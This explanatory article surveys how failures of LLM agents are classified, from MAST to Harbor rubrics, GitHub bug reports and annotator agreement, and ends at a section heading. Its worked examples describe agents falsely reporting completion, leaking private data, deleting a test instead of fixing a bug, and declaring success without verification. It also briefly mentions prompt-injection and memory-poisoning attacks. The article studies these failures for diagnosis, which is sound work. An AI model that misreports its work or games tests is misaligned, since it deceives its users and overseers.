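# Failure-mode taxonomies for LLM agents: how agent failures are classified and what the categories leave out

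## What is an agent failure, and how can it be classified?

An LLM agent is a large language model, a program trained to produce text, that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. The tools may be a web search, a calendar, a database or a command line. The software developer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent more briefly as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

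Because agents act, they can fail in ways that a chatbot cannot. An agent may delete the wrong file, send the same request forty times, or report work that it never did. A failure mode is a named, recurring way of going wrong, and a failure taxonomy is a set of defined failure modes. For example, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which covers systems in which several agents work together.

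Developers use taxonomies to decide where to look for a bug, and evaluators use them to compare systems that have similar success rates but fail in different ways. Security teams need a list of the failures an attacker could cause. Regulators and auditors need common terms for incidents. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews several schemes, including the COMPEL framework, which gives regulators and auditors a glossary.

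### One run, step by step

In an invented example, an office manager asks an agent to move Friday's supplier meeting from 10:00 to 14:00 and tell everyone invited. The program around the model passes on this request with descriptions of three tools, which search the calendar, change an entry and send email. The model writes a plan to find the entry, change the time and email the guests. It then writes a tool call, a line of structured text with the name of the search tool and the words to look for. The model cannot access the calendar directly, so the program reads the line, runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The result contains the time of the meeting, the guests (two colleagues and the supplier's sales manager) and a private note by the organiser with the highest price the firm will pay.

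The agent next calls the change tool with the time "Friday 14:00". The tool accepts only full numerical dates, a rule missing from its description, and it returns "invalid date". The agent repeats the identical call four times and gets the same error each time. It then moves to the next step of its plan and emails all the guests that the meeting is now at 14:00, pasting in the whole calendar entry, including the private note. In its final answer, it tells the manager that the meeting has moved and that everyone has been notified. The trace is the full record from the goal to that answer.

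### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A *failure* is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

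In the calendar run, the gap in the tool description is a fault. In the vocabulary of the 2004 paper, it was dormant until an agent had to write a date. The change call activated the fault and produced an error, first a malformed date and then a calendar entry that had not moved, although the agent continued as if it had. The failure occurred when the agent sent the emails and the final answer. If the supplier also uses an agent to keep a diary, the wrong email is an external fault for that agent and can start the chain again.

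An error does not always lead to a failure. If the agent had responded to the first "invalid date" with a different format, the run would have contained a fault and an error but no failure. Traces contain many errors that the agent recovers from, so an annotator who counts every rejected call is measuring something different from one who counts only wrong outcomes.

A *symptom* is what an observer sees go wrong. The *root cause* is the earliest defect without which the failure would not have happened. To test a candidate, one can imagine it fixed. If the tool description had included the date rule, the agent would probably have changed the entry on the first attempt, and the manager would have received a true report. But the supplier would still have received the price note, because the search tool returns private notes along with guest lists. The trace therefore contains two failures with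 different root causes.

Even in the calendar case, the agent could have avoided the false report by checking the entry again before giving its final answer. Avižienis and colleagues observe that later examination often traces a system failure to several coexisting faults. Defining the root cause as the earliest fault singles out one of them, but that fault may not be the easiest to repair.

People can also disagree about whether an agent failed at all. The 2004 paper judges failure against the system's purpose rather than its written specification, since a service can meet the specification and still be useless to the person who asked for it. Suppose the agent had emailed only the guests who had accepted the invitation. Two sensible annotators could disagree about whether that counts as telling "everyone invited", even before they try to classify the failure.

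### Four everyday labels

Practitioners describe many agent failures with a handful of familiar labels, and four of them fit the calendar run:

- *Tool misuse*: the agent picks the wrong tool or gives it wrong arguments.
- *Looping*: the agent repeats steps without making progress.
- *False completion*: the agent reports a task as done when it is not.
- *Leakage*: the agent discloses data or internal details to someone not entitled to them.

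The labels are compatible because each describes a different aspect of the failure. Tool misuse concerns which action went wrong, looping concerns the pattern of the run over several steps, false completion concerns what the agent claimed, and leakage concerns the harm that followed. Each label also requires different evidence. An annotator can identify tool misuse from one call and the tool's real requirements, and can usually identify looping from the sequence of calls. To establish false completion, the annotator has to open the calendar, and to establish leakage, they have to know who was allowed to see the price.

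The older vocabulary covers part of this. Leakage is a loss of confidentiality, which Avižienis and colleagues define as the absence of unauthorized disclosure of information. False completion falls under what they call an unsignaled failure, in which the system delivers incorrect service without warning. It is a harmful variety because the system reports success when it should raise an alarm. MAST has no single mode called false completion. Its nearest modes, as *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) describes them, are premature termination (the agent stops before the task is complete) and incorrect verification (the agent approves an erroneous output).

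Repetition counts as looping only when it happens "without making progress". An agent that asks a server every minute whether a long job has finished is repeating itself, but it is doing its work. Loops can also have different causes. In the calendar run, the agent ignored a plain message. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) discusses a bug report on AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents, in which an agent failed to stop because the framework's termination logic was defective.

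Lists from industry tend to mix answers to all these questions. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* reproduces one from the company Latitude with six modes: partial completion, hallucinated completion, action misapplication, context overflow, reasoning-action disconnect and infinite loops. Context overflow (more text than the model can take in at once) is a mechanism, and it could easily cause a partial completion. The list works as a checklist, but because one failure can fit two modes, the counts for each mode are not shares of a whole.

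### What a taxonomy can sort by

The alternative to one mixed list is to ask several questions about each failure and keep the answers apart. Six dimensions recur in the literature. For the two failures in the calendar run the answers look like this:

| Dimension | Question | The meeting time | The price note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | What does an observer see? | The entry stands at 10:00, the report gives 14:00 | The supplier has the firm's price limit |
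| Mechanism | How did it go wrong? | A malformed date, resent unchanged | A whole entry pasted into an email |
| Workflow stage | At what point? | Execution, at the change call | Execution, at the email |
| Responsible component | Which part needs repair? | Tool description, retry logic | Search tool, rules for outgoing mail |
| Attacker | Did anyone bring it about on purpose? | No | No |
| Harm | Who lost what? | Staff and supplier turn up four hours apart | The firm bargains from a weaker position |

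A failed tool call shows why it helps to separate symptom from mechanism and responsibility. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) describe three versions in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*. If the agent invents a wrong argument, they code tool misuse and hold the agent responsible. If the request is valid but the outside service is down, they code an external tool failure. If the service returns a malformed response and the agent doesn't check it, they may call the responsibility mixed. The user sees much the same thing in all three cases, but each needs a fix in a different place. The calendar run is hard to fit into this scheme, as real cases often are. Nobody had told the agent the date format, so it could hardly have avoided its first bad call, but it could have avoided the fifth.

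Li and colleagues classify failures by workflow stage: conditions inherited from the model's training, interpretation of the goal, planning, execution and the final answer. They assign a failure to the stage where the responsible defect entered, if the evidence shows it, and otherwise to the stage where the failure first became visible. Choosing the wrong tool in the plan is a planning failure, while calling the right tool with malformed arguments is an execution failure. They also record which capability was at fault. For example, a malformed command falls under acting, and a retry that ignores the error message falls under self-regulation.

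Shah and colleagues classify agent failures by component, using four groups: reasoning and control, context and memory, tools and integration, and the underlying infrastructure. They list symptoms and root causes separately. A developer can use such a scheme to find the relevant code, but it is less useful to a customer, who doesn't see the components.

Whether an attacker was involved needs its own dimension, because the visible failure can be identical with and without one. *LumiMAS* (2025), a framework for monitoring multi-agent systems, links the MAST mode "task derailment" both to hallucination, where a model makes something up unprompted, and to attacks that inject instructions or poison an agent's memory. In the calendar run, the email would have looked the same if the supplier had written into the invitation that replies must quote the entry in full. Avižienis and colleagues call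 an attack a malicious external fault, and add that it normally needs a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one do damage. Cases without an attacker can also be harmful. A control incident, for example, is a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches its task or oversight limits though no operator or attacker told it to act.

Harm needs a separate scale from mechanism, because a failure with a trivial mechanism can have serious results. The 2004 paper grades severity differently for different kinds of loss. For example, it grades outages by their length and disclosures by the type of information disclosed.

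A scheme that classifies failures along several separate dimensions can describe many kinds of failure with few terms. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints with two values each, such as malicious or non-malicious, and internal or external. That gives 2⁸ = 256 conceivable combinations, of which they judged 31 likely. Such a scheme takes a lot of work to apply, because an annotator has to find evidence for each viewpoint, and a short bug report may contain evidence for only two or three.

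### One label or several

Under *single-label coding*, each failure receives exactly one category, its primary label. The shares then add up to 100%, which makes them easy to chart and compare. But the calendar run fits at least four categories, so annotators need a precedence rule to choose one. An annotator who goes by the earliest visible mistake chooses tool misuse, one who goes by what the manager was told chooses false completion, and one who goes by the worst consequence chooses leakage. All three have read the trace correctly. A finding that "30% of failures are tool misuse" therefore depends on the precedence rule as well as on how the agents behaved.

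With *multi-label coding*, an annotator can assign several categories to one failure, in effect answering yes or no for each category. The annotator does not have to leave out any category that applies, but the categories' shares of failures can add up to far more than 100%, and the labels alone do not show which problem led to which.

Two of Li and colleagues' labelling rules make the choice easier. The first allows one primary value per dimension, so each failure receives both a primary stage and a primary type. They note that other stages may also have contributed. The second splits the material, before labelling, into failure episodes that each contain one occurrence of one fault. Under that rule, the meeting time and the price note would be separate episodes, which would remove much of the conflict between labels.

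### Measuring agreement

Categories are of little use if two people apply them differently. To find out, researchers have two annotators label the same traces separately, using a codebook of written definitions and boundary rules. The share of traces on which the two match is the raw agreement. Some of it is luck, and Cohen's kappa is the usual correction:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

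A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Suppose two annotators mark whether looping occurs in 100 traces. Both say yes in 8, both say no in 84, and each alone says yes in 4, so observed agreement is 92%. Each annotator said yes 12 times and no 88 times. If they had answered at random at those rates, both would say yes in 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4% of traces and both would say no in 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4%. Chance agreement is therefore 78.9%, and kappa is (0.920 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.62. This lower score is reasonable because the annotators agreed on only half of the 16 traces in which at least one of them saw a loop.

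The gap between raw agreement and kappa is wider for rare categories. If the same two people had each said yes to 4 loops that the other said no to, and had both said no to the remaining 92 cases, raw agreement would still be 92%, but kappa would be about −0.04. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports an item with 97% agreement and a kappa of 0.027 in a test of a health-care checklist. The test had eight raters and used a version of kappa for more than two. Almost all the answers were the same, so the raters had little chance to show that they could tell the cases apart.

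Chance agreement has more than one definition. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* describes a variant in which each observer tosses a fair coin. Chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is then 50%, and the same labels for the 100 traces above would score 0.84 instead of 0.62. A high score under either definition does not mean the labels are correct. Two annotators who both trust the agent's final answer will wrongly agree that the calendar run contains no false completion.

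Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories*, point out that Cohen's formula also assumes mutually exclusive categories. Tool misuse and leakage violate this assumption because they can occur together, but a yes-or-no label for a single category, such as looping, satisfies it. For multi-label coding by two annotators, a common solution is therefore to compute one kappa per category and average them. This fails when neither annotator ever uses a category, because chance agreement is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. The alternative is to average the observed and the chance agreement over all categories, then apply the formula once. Moons and Vandervieren cite a simulation in which this pooled kappa was almost always closer to the true value than the averaged kappa.

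## How are categories derived from recorded agent runs?

Researchers have derived failure categories from recorded runs in two main ways. In the first, people read a sample of runs, note what goes wrong and group their notes, which is how Cemri and colleagues built MAST. In the second, a language model reads each failed run and writes down a cause, and the researchers then group the causes. The two methods have produced lists with surprisingly little in common.

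### From 150 traces to a codebook

Cemri and colleagues began with 150 traces from five multi-agent systems, whose agents communicate in text. MetaGPT and ChatDev imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as programmer and reviewer. HyperAgent imitates an engineering team that repairs existing code. AG2 is a general framework for building agents, used here with two agents that solve mathematics problems together. AppWorld simulates everyday services such as email and music streaming, and in this study a supervisor agent assigned work to agents that each specialised in one service. The researchers chose systems with different structures and purposes so that a failure seen in several of them would be unlikely to be specific to one program. They describe the tasks as programming and mathematics, although AppWorld's include tasks such as giving five stars to every song in a user's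 playlists.

Six experts read the traces using grounded theory, a method set out by the sociologists Glaser and Strauss in 1967. They start without a list of expected failures and attach a short note, or code, to each stretch of a trace where something goes wrong (*open coding*). They compare each new note with earlier ones, including notes on other systems, to decide whether it describes the same behaviour or a new one (*constant comparison*). They also write memos on what they notice, and turn groups of similar notes into named modes with definitions. They stop when further traces no longer produce new modes (*theoretical saturation*).

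The 150 traces averaged over 15,000 lines each, and each of the six experts spent more than 20 hours on them. If the experts spent about 120 hours in total and no two of them read the same trace, they had 48 minutes per trace, or roughly five lines a second. They must have skimmed or searched much of the text. That is a sensible way to read repetitive logs, but it makes some failures, such as loops, easier to find than others, such as a wrong assumption on line 9,000.

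The researchers drafted a taxonomy from the notes, then tested whether they could apply it consistently. In each of three rounds, three annotators separately labelled five randomly chosen traces, met to settle their disagreements, and rewrote, added, merged or removed modes. The rounds covered 15 traces in all, and settling the disagreements alone took about ten hours. In the final rounds, the annotators' average kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.88. Modes that the three could not apply in the same way had to be changed or removed, so the rounds shaped the taxonomy's content as well as its wording.

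Labelling a large collection by hand would have cost too much, so Cemri and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model prompted to assign the labels. They gave OpenAI's o1 a trace, the 14 definitions and some labelled examples, and asked which modes occurred and why, at an average cost of about $1.80 per trace. The judge's labels agreed with the experts' labels at a kappa of 0.77. The researchers also had people apply the finished taxonomy to OpenManus and Magentic-One, two systems that had not been used to develop it, and the definitions needed no changes. The judge then labelled 1,642 traces from all seven systems.

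### One failure, from trace to label

The paper illustrates the labelling with a run from AppWorld. The supervisor agent tells a phone agent to log in to the user's phone app with a password and an email address as the username. The phone agent opens the app's documentation, which describes the username as the account's phone number, but still tries to log in with the email address. The app returns "Invalid credentials". The phone agent tells the supervisor that the credentials are incorrect and asks for the right ones, but doesn't mention that the username has to be a phone number. The supervisor doesn't ask what was wrong with the credentials. The login attempts keep failing, and the task fails.

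Cemri and colleagues call this *information withholding*: an agent fails to pass on something that could change another agent's decision. The supervisor had access to the user's contact details, so one more sentence from the phone agent would probably have solved the problem.

In a HyperAgent run, a navigator agent, whose job was to find the relevant code, worked out a possible fix for a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib but never told the planner agent. Under constant comparison, this run falls under the same failure mode as the failed login, even though the two look very different in a log, because in both runs one agent has information that another agent lacks and could use.

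Choosing a label still takes judgement. The phone agent read a rule and broke it in its next call, which looks like a mismatch between reasoning and action, and the supervisor could have asked for clarification. MAST has modes for both, but the paper's caption lists only withholding as the failure mode, though it also mentions the supervisor's silence. In the HyperAgent run, by contrast, the researchers assigned a second mode because devising fixes was not the navigator's job.

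### The 14 modes

The October 2025 version of the paper sorts the failure modes into three categories. The shares below come from the judge's labels on the 1,642 traces.

| Category | Mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues (44.2%) | Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a stated requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its role, for example as if it were another agent | 1.5% |
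| | Step repetition | An agent needlessly redoes a step that is already complete | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | Recent messages drop out and the agent continues from an earlier point | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | The agents don't recognise that they should stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Conversation reset | A dialogue starts again for no good reason | 2.2% |
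| | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or missing information instead of asking | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent doesn't share something that another agent needs | 0.8% |
| | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent told it | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons its way to one action and takes another | 13.2% |
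| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | The agents stop before they have met the goal | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or only part of it | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | An agent checks the result but does it badly | 9.1% |

The paper illustrates the category *unaware of termination conditions* with a mathematics problem about ribbon and gift bows that lacks the necessary quantities. One agent correctly says that it cannot solve the problem, and the other keeps replying with the same instruction to continue. In the example of *task derailment*, an agent has to work out how much John spent on goats and cows. It finds the right answer, $4,500, but then calculates how much money he has left and submits that instead.

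Of the everyday labels from the calendar run, looping corresponds closely to step repetition. Tool misuse and leakage have no mode of their own.

An annotator can observe that an agent broke a requirement, but that alone doesn't show whether the design or the model was to blame. The category name "system design issues" suggests that a better design would prevent these failures, and Cemri and colleagues argue that design matters more than people assume. But when they ran MetaGPT on programming tasks with two different models, GPT-4o produced 39% fewer failures in this category than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the design was the same. The gap was even larger between two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder and the older, smaller CodeLlama. With MetaGPT, the judge found disobeyed task specifications in 12 of 100 runs with Qwen2.5-Coder and in 94 of 100 with CodeLlama.

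### What the percentages count

The paper's "prevalence" figure for each mode is that mode's share of all the labels the judge assigned. The word suggests the share of runs in which the mode occurs, but the figures can't be that, because a run can receive more than one label and the 14 figures still add up to exactly 100%.

Cemri and colleagues' run counts for individual systems show the difference between label share and prevalence. In 100 ChatDev runs with Qwen2.5-Coder, the judge assigned 293 labels and found step repetition in 96 runs. Step repetition therefore made up 33% of the labels (96/293) but had a prevalence of 96%.

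Label shares also give more weight to runs in which more things went wrong. The judge assigned 801 labels to 100 ChatDev runs with CodeLlama and 213 to 100 MetaGPT runs with Qwen2.5-Coder. If the two sets are pooled, the ChatDev runs count for nearly four times as much as the MetaGPT runs.

The mix of systems also affects how common each failure appears overall. AG2, MetaGPT and ChatDev supply 1,357 of the 1,642 traces, while AppWorld, HyperAgent and OpenManus supply 30 each. The paper reports that AppWorld's agents often stop too early, but its 30 traces have little effect on the overall share of premature termination.

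This is probably why published splits between the three categories differ. The paper itself gives two, one in its main figure and one in a diagram of its method. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* attributes a third split to MAST and calls the first category "Specification Issues".

| Where the split appears | Traces | System design | Inter-agent | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main figure, Cemri and colleagues | 1,642 | 44.2% | 32.3% | 23.5% |
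| Method diagram, same paper | not stated | 37.2% | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* | over 200 | 41.8% | 36.9% | 21.3% |

The order of the modes also changes. In the method diagram, the most common mode is disobeying the task specification, at 15.2%, and information withholding is at 6.0% instead of 0.8%. MAST does not establish whether verification accounts for a fifth of failures or almost a third, because its percentages describe particular collections of runs that were not sampled to represent agents in general.

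### MAST on newer models

All 1,642 traces come from models released in early 2025 or before. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini produced 919 of the traces, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 323, and the two open models 400. Newer models may not fail in the same ways.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* applies MAST to runs by three models and reports what it describes as prevalence rates across its own trajectories. The rates for nine modes and two categories match the published MAST shares to the decimal place. Different agents on different tasks would not produce that match, so the figures are very probably copied from MAST and do little to confirm its results.

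Better evidence comes from IBM Research and the University of California, Berkeley, where MAST originated. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applies the taxonomy to 310 traces from IT-Bench, a benchmark of IT work. The agent plays a site reliability engineer, who keeps an online service running, and has to search logs and measurements to find out why part of a system has failed. The researchers kept the agent program the same, changed the model, and scored the runs by recall, the share of the correct answers that the agent found.

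| | Gemini-3-Flash | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Mean recall | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Distinct modes per failed trace | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 31% | 92% (failed traces) | 94% |
| Loss of conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |

The old failure modes still occur. They accumulate in the runs of the two weaker models, where one early mismatch between reasoning and action often leads the agent to depart from its instructions and then from the task. Kimi-K2 derailed in about a quarter of its failed runs, typically because a tool returned a small error and the agent began debugging its own investigation scripts instead of the outage. Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs showed 2.6 modes on average, so Sebin and colleagues overstate slightly when they describe it as failing through a single isolated mistake.

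Step repetition appeared in more than 90% of Kimi-K2's *successful* runs. The researchers class it as harmless here because an engineer often has to query the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. But MAST defines the mode as *unnecessary* repetition. If the repeated queries were useful, the label was wrong, and a definition written from coding and mathematics runs seems to work poorly for tasks that involve monitoring change.

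The article is less clear about which modes cause a run to fail. It calls incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure and reports a 52% increase in this mode in failed Gemini-3-Flash runs over successful ones, without saying whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. Later it lists incorrect verification among the modes from which agents can recover. It also describes reasoning-action mismatch as both a predictor of failure and recoverable. It doesn't say whether people or a language model assigned the labels.

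Sebin and colleagues also had to adapt MAST for IT-Bench, which tests an agent with its tools, because several of MAST's modes involve ignoring a second agent or withholding information from it. They widened the inter-agent category to include how agents interact with their environment. Because they labelled failures from a fixed list of 14 modes, they could show that known modes persist but could not have found new ones.

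### Clustering one-sentence causes

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, used the other method of building a taxonomy. Their main aim was to run many benchmarks through one system. They tested eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, in fields including software, mathematics, science and finance. Each model ran in two *harnesses*, the programs that supply a model's tools and call it in a loop. This produced about 300,000 runs, far too many for six experts to read.

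To get categories, the researchers sampled failed runs from every benchmark, model and harness. They gave each run to a separate copy of Claude Opus 4.7, along with the task's instructions and the output of the *verifier*, the program that grades the result. Each copy wrote one sentence on the root cause. The paper's examples include "terminated declaring success without running the verifier" and a description of an agent that deleted a test instead of fixing the bug. The researchers clustered the sentences, reviewed the clusters and merged near-duplicates. They then wrote a rubric for each remaining cluster, with a definition and examples that an annotator can use to give a yes-or-no answer.

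Human annotators then tested the rubrics. Two panels of three annotators labelled the same failed runs, and the researchers set aside six rubrics on which the panels agreed poorly, leaving 12. Next, they tuned an LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, by editing the rubric texts over 14 rounds. The judge matched the human labels acceptably on only six of the 12, so the results combine the other six under "Others".

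The paper's counts are slightly inconsistent. It reports 16 rubrics after merging but lists 18. It gives the number of hand-labelled runs as both 200 and 182, and the number of judged runs as both 6,028 and 5,898, while the rows of the results table add up to 5,889. These discrepancies are too small to affect the main results, which cover hard tasks attempted by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranges below cover the six combinations of model and harness.

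| Rubric | What happens | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong factual answer | The agent gives a short answer and it is wrong | 23.2–27.3% |
| Algorithmic bug | The approach is defensible but the code has a specific defect | 15.3–22.5% |
| Hidden-test regression | The tests supplied with the task pass, but the verifier's fuller tests fail | 4.9–10.0% |
| Silent deliverable | The agent treats the task as done without producing the required file or answer | 1.4–7.3% |
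| Environment block | Missing data, tools or network access stop the agent | 2.9–9.3% |
| Syntax or language error | The code doesn't parse or compile | 0.6–1.4% |
| Others | Six rubrics, including timeouts and false claims of success | 16.7–24.3% |

Unlike MAST's percentages, these are shares of runs. The judge could assign up to three rubrics to a run, or none. The columns add up to between 79% and 86%, depending on the model and harness. A run with more than one label counts more than once in that sum, so at least 14% to 21% of the failed runs received no label.

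### Why the two lists differ

The most common failure mode in MAST is step repetition, which none of the 18 Harbor rubrics describes. The closest rubric covers timeouts. MAST has no mode for an agent that simply gets the answer wrong, which is the most common failure in the Harbor results.

In one of MAST's examples, an AG2 agent has to work out what Scarlett spent on an aquarium, rocks, coral, fish food and 20 fish. The problem doesn't give a price for the fish. The agent confuses the number of fish with their cost, enters 20 dollars, and answers $43. Cemri and colleagues label the run *no or incomplete verification* because the mistake wasn't caught. Under the Harbor rubrics it would more likely count as a wrong answer or a faulty calculation. Both descriptions are accurate, but a developer following the first would add a checking step, while one following the second would try to improve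 how the model reads a problem.

Part of the difference comes from the material, since MAST's founding traces are conversations between agents and most of the Harbor runs involve a single agent. The method probably contributes too. Someone who reads a dialogue without a preset list of categories notices what happens in it, including habits that may not have affected the outcome. A model that is given the verifier's output and asked to explain the failure in one sentence will tend to describe what was wrong with what the agent produced.

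### What each method can miss

Saturation means only that the readers stopped finding new modes in the traces they had chosen. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in each of MAST's systems share an orchestrator and a workspace. It lists failures that MAST lacks, which arise only when agents work for different people and hold private information. Commercial products are also hard to include. Cemri and colleagues tried Manus, a closed general-purpose agent, which solved 60% of a set of programming tasks. But they could not get full traces, so they could not use its failures on the other 40% to build the taxonomy.

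An LLM judge can also miss failures, as a later project that reused these traces suggests. *MASIF* (2026) looks for what it calls implicit failures, problems in the process of a run, in 1,048 of the MAST traces and 780 others. It excluded the MAST traces whose outcomes nobody could verify or reproduce. Its judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much newer model than o1. Two people audited 45 of the labelled runs, in which the judge had reported 73 failures. They upheld most of these but found 21 that it had missed. Only five of those 21 were found by both people, so human readers miss many failures too.

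The Harbor method can cover far more runs, but it records only one sentence about each. One sentence about the calendar run would probably have mentioned either the false report or the leaked price limit, but not both. The method also starts from runs that the verifier rejected. If the calendar agent had got the date right, a verifier that checked only the calendar would have passed the run, and the leak would not have been in the sample. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which also builds its taxonomy from incorrect runs, acknowledges that this design cannot capture every problem in correct runs.

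Dropping the rubrics on which people disagree causes a subtler loss. Shi and colleagues set aside six, including *specification-verification mismatch*, which covers runs where the agent follows the instructions but the verifier checks for something else. Such runs are common. The researchers audited the hardest candidate tasks by hand and rejected about a third as broken. In one programming task, most agents passed 162 of 168 tests, and the other six required a data format that the task description never mentioned. Without that rubric, the judge has no suitable label for the run. It can leave the run unlabelled, which may account for part of the 14% to 21%, or choose a label that blames the agent. Low agreement was a fair reason to distrust the count for this category, but it didn't show that the failures were rare.

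*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) tries to combine the two methods. Its system, AutoTraceGT, uses language models to carry out the steps of grounded theory. One agent reads a trace and attaches any number of codes. Another groups the codes from a batch of traces into categories, and a third compares each batch with the existing codebook and revises it. The system records the revisions so that a person can check how a category came about. AutoTraceGT removes the limit of one sentence per run and allows new categories to appear as more traces come in. However, a model still selects which incidents to code, and any incident the first agent skips never reaches the codebook.

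## What do bug reports show that recorded runs do not?

A trace begins once an agent is running, so it misses failures in installing the software or in setting up and paying for access to the model. In the studies of recorded runs, the researchers did this setup, and if an installation failed, there was no run to label. Ordinary users report such problems on GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code. They describe the problem in an *issue*, and developers propose a change to the code in a *pull request*. An issue about an agent that never started may well contain an error message, an argument about the cause and a link to the repair.

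Bug reports have the opposite weakness. People write them about what they notice, and a crash is easier to notice than a bad plan.

### Splitting reports into episodes

Li and colleagues built their taxonomy from failures described in research papers and failures reported on GitHub. They searched GitHub for phrases such as "agentic workflow" and "agentic system" combined with terms such as "bug", "loop", "timeout", "wrong tool" and "crash". The searches ran to mid-2025 and returned about 7,000 hits, or 5,313 distinct issues and pull requests. A fuzzy text match, which tolerates small differences in wording, cut these to 1,109. Removing duplicates, ordinary software bugs and reports with too little context left 995.

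An issue is a poor unit to count because one thread may contain several unrelated faults or many comments about the same fault. The researchers therefore had a language model that had not seen the taxonomy split each report into steps with a single fault, and they checked the splits by hand. They merged repeated descriptions of one event and kept different faults separate. They found at least one qualifying failure in 467 issues and pull requests from 229 code repositories. These reports yielded 3,654 candidate steps, of which 1,196 qualified as failure episodes. Of the 467 reports, 301 contained more than one episode, so a study with one label per report would have missed many failures.

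The other evidence is 397 records from about five years of papers on tool-using, autonomous and multi-agent systems. A paper was included only if it described at least one failure concretely enough to extract. A record does not show how many runs the failure affected.

### Responsibility, type, stage and capability

Annotators coded four things for each episode. *Responsibility* is agentic if the agent could have avoided the failure, non-agentic if outside conditions caused it, and mixed if both contributed or the evidence favoured neither. The three versions of the failed tool call described earlier differ in responsibility. *Type* is the mechanism, chosen from a list of 65. *Stage* is one of the five workflow stages, from the model's training to the final answer. *Capability* is the function involved: perception, learning, reasoning, actuation (carrying out concrete actions), self-regulation,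 or interaction with people and other agents. For example, annotators coded reasoning when an agent picked the wrong algorithm and learning when it lost its context.

The researchers first built the list of types from the papers. After open coding, they merged labels for the same mechanism and separated similar-looking failures that had different causes or needed different repairs. They then tried the list on the GitHub episodes and added a type only when several unmatched episodes shared a mechanism. After each change, they reviewed the records they had already coded. The final list has 65 types, of which 34 are agentic, 22 non-agentic and nine mixed. It includes general types for cases where responsibility is clear but the mechanism isn't.

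One experienced software engineer did the main annotation, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as a second reviewer, and a second person relabelled a sample, with kappas between 0.61 and 0.79. Responsibility for the GitHub episodes is split almost evenly, with 618 labelled agentic (51.7%), 568 non-agentic (47.5%) and ten mixed. Ten is surprisingly few, since an agent that meets a broken tool usually has some choice about what to do next. The low count probably reflects the rule that annotators should look for a dominant source before using the mixed label. The literature records also have responsibility labels, but a language model supplied some of them and not all of them were checked, so Li and colleagues decline to compare the two distributions.

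### Papers and GitHub compared

The other three codes allow a comparison. The table gives each source's percentages for some of the largest differences and for one capability on which the sources nearly agree.

| | GitHub episodes | Literature records |
|---|---|---|
| **Type** | | |
| External API or tool failure | 26.3% | 2.8% |
| Tool misuse | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Input formatting failure | 5.4% | 0.0% |
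| Unsafe code execution | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| Perception interpretation failure | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| Planning failure | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| **Stage** | | |
| Model and training | 6.0% | 30.2% |
| Planning | 5.9% | 24.9% |
| Execution | 77.3% | 30.7% |
| **Capability** | | |
| Actuation | 65.5% | 17.4% |
| Reasoning | 10.8% | 27.7% |
| Self-regulation | 11.6% | 12.6% |

An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that one program accepts from another. GitHub supplied 315 episodes of external API or tool failure, and the papers supplied 11. For planning failures, GitHub supplied 8 episodes and the papers 32.

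Self-regulation, which covers loops such as the ignored error in the calendar run, makes up about an eighth of each collection. The shares may be similar because loops are easy to notice, both for researchers reading a trace and for users, who see them on the screen or the bill.

Neither collection consists of recorded runs, but both can be roughly compared with MAST, the taxonomy drawn from traces. Reasoning-action mismatch accounts for 13.2% of MAST's labels. The nearest type in Li and colleagues' list, plan-execution mismatch, accounts for 1.0% of GitHub episodes. The two percentages count different things, so the size of the gap means little, but a lower share on GitHub makes sense because nobody can report a mismatch without having read the agent's reasoning. Tool and service failures show the opposite pattern, with most GitHub episodes falling into types that have no counterpart in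 MAST.

### Tool and code actions during execution

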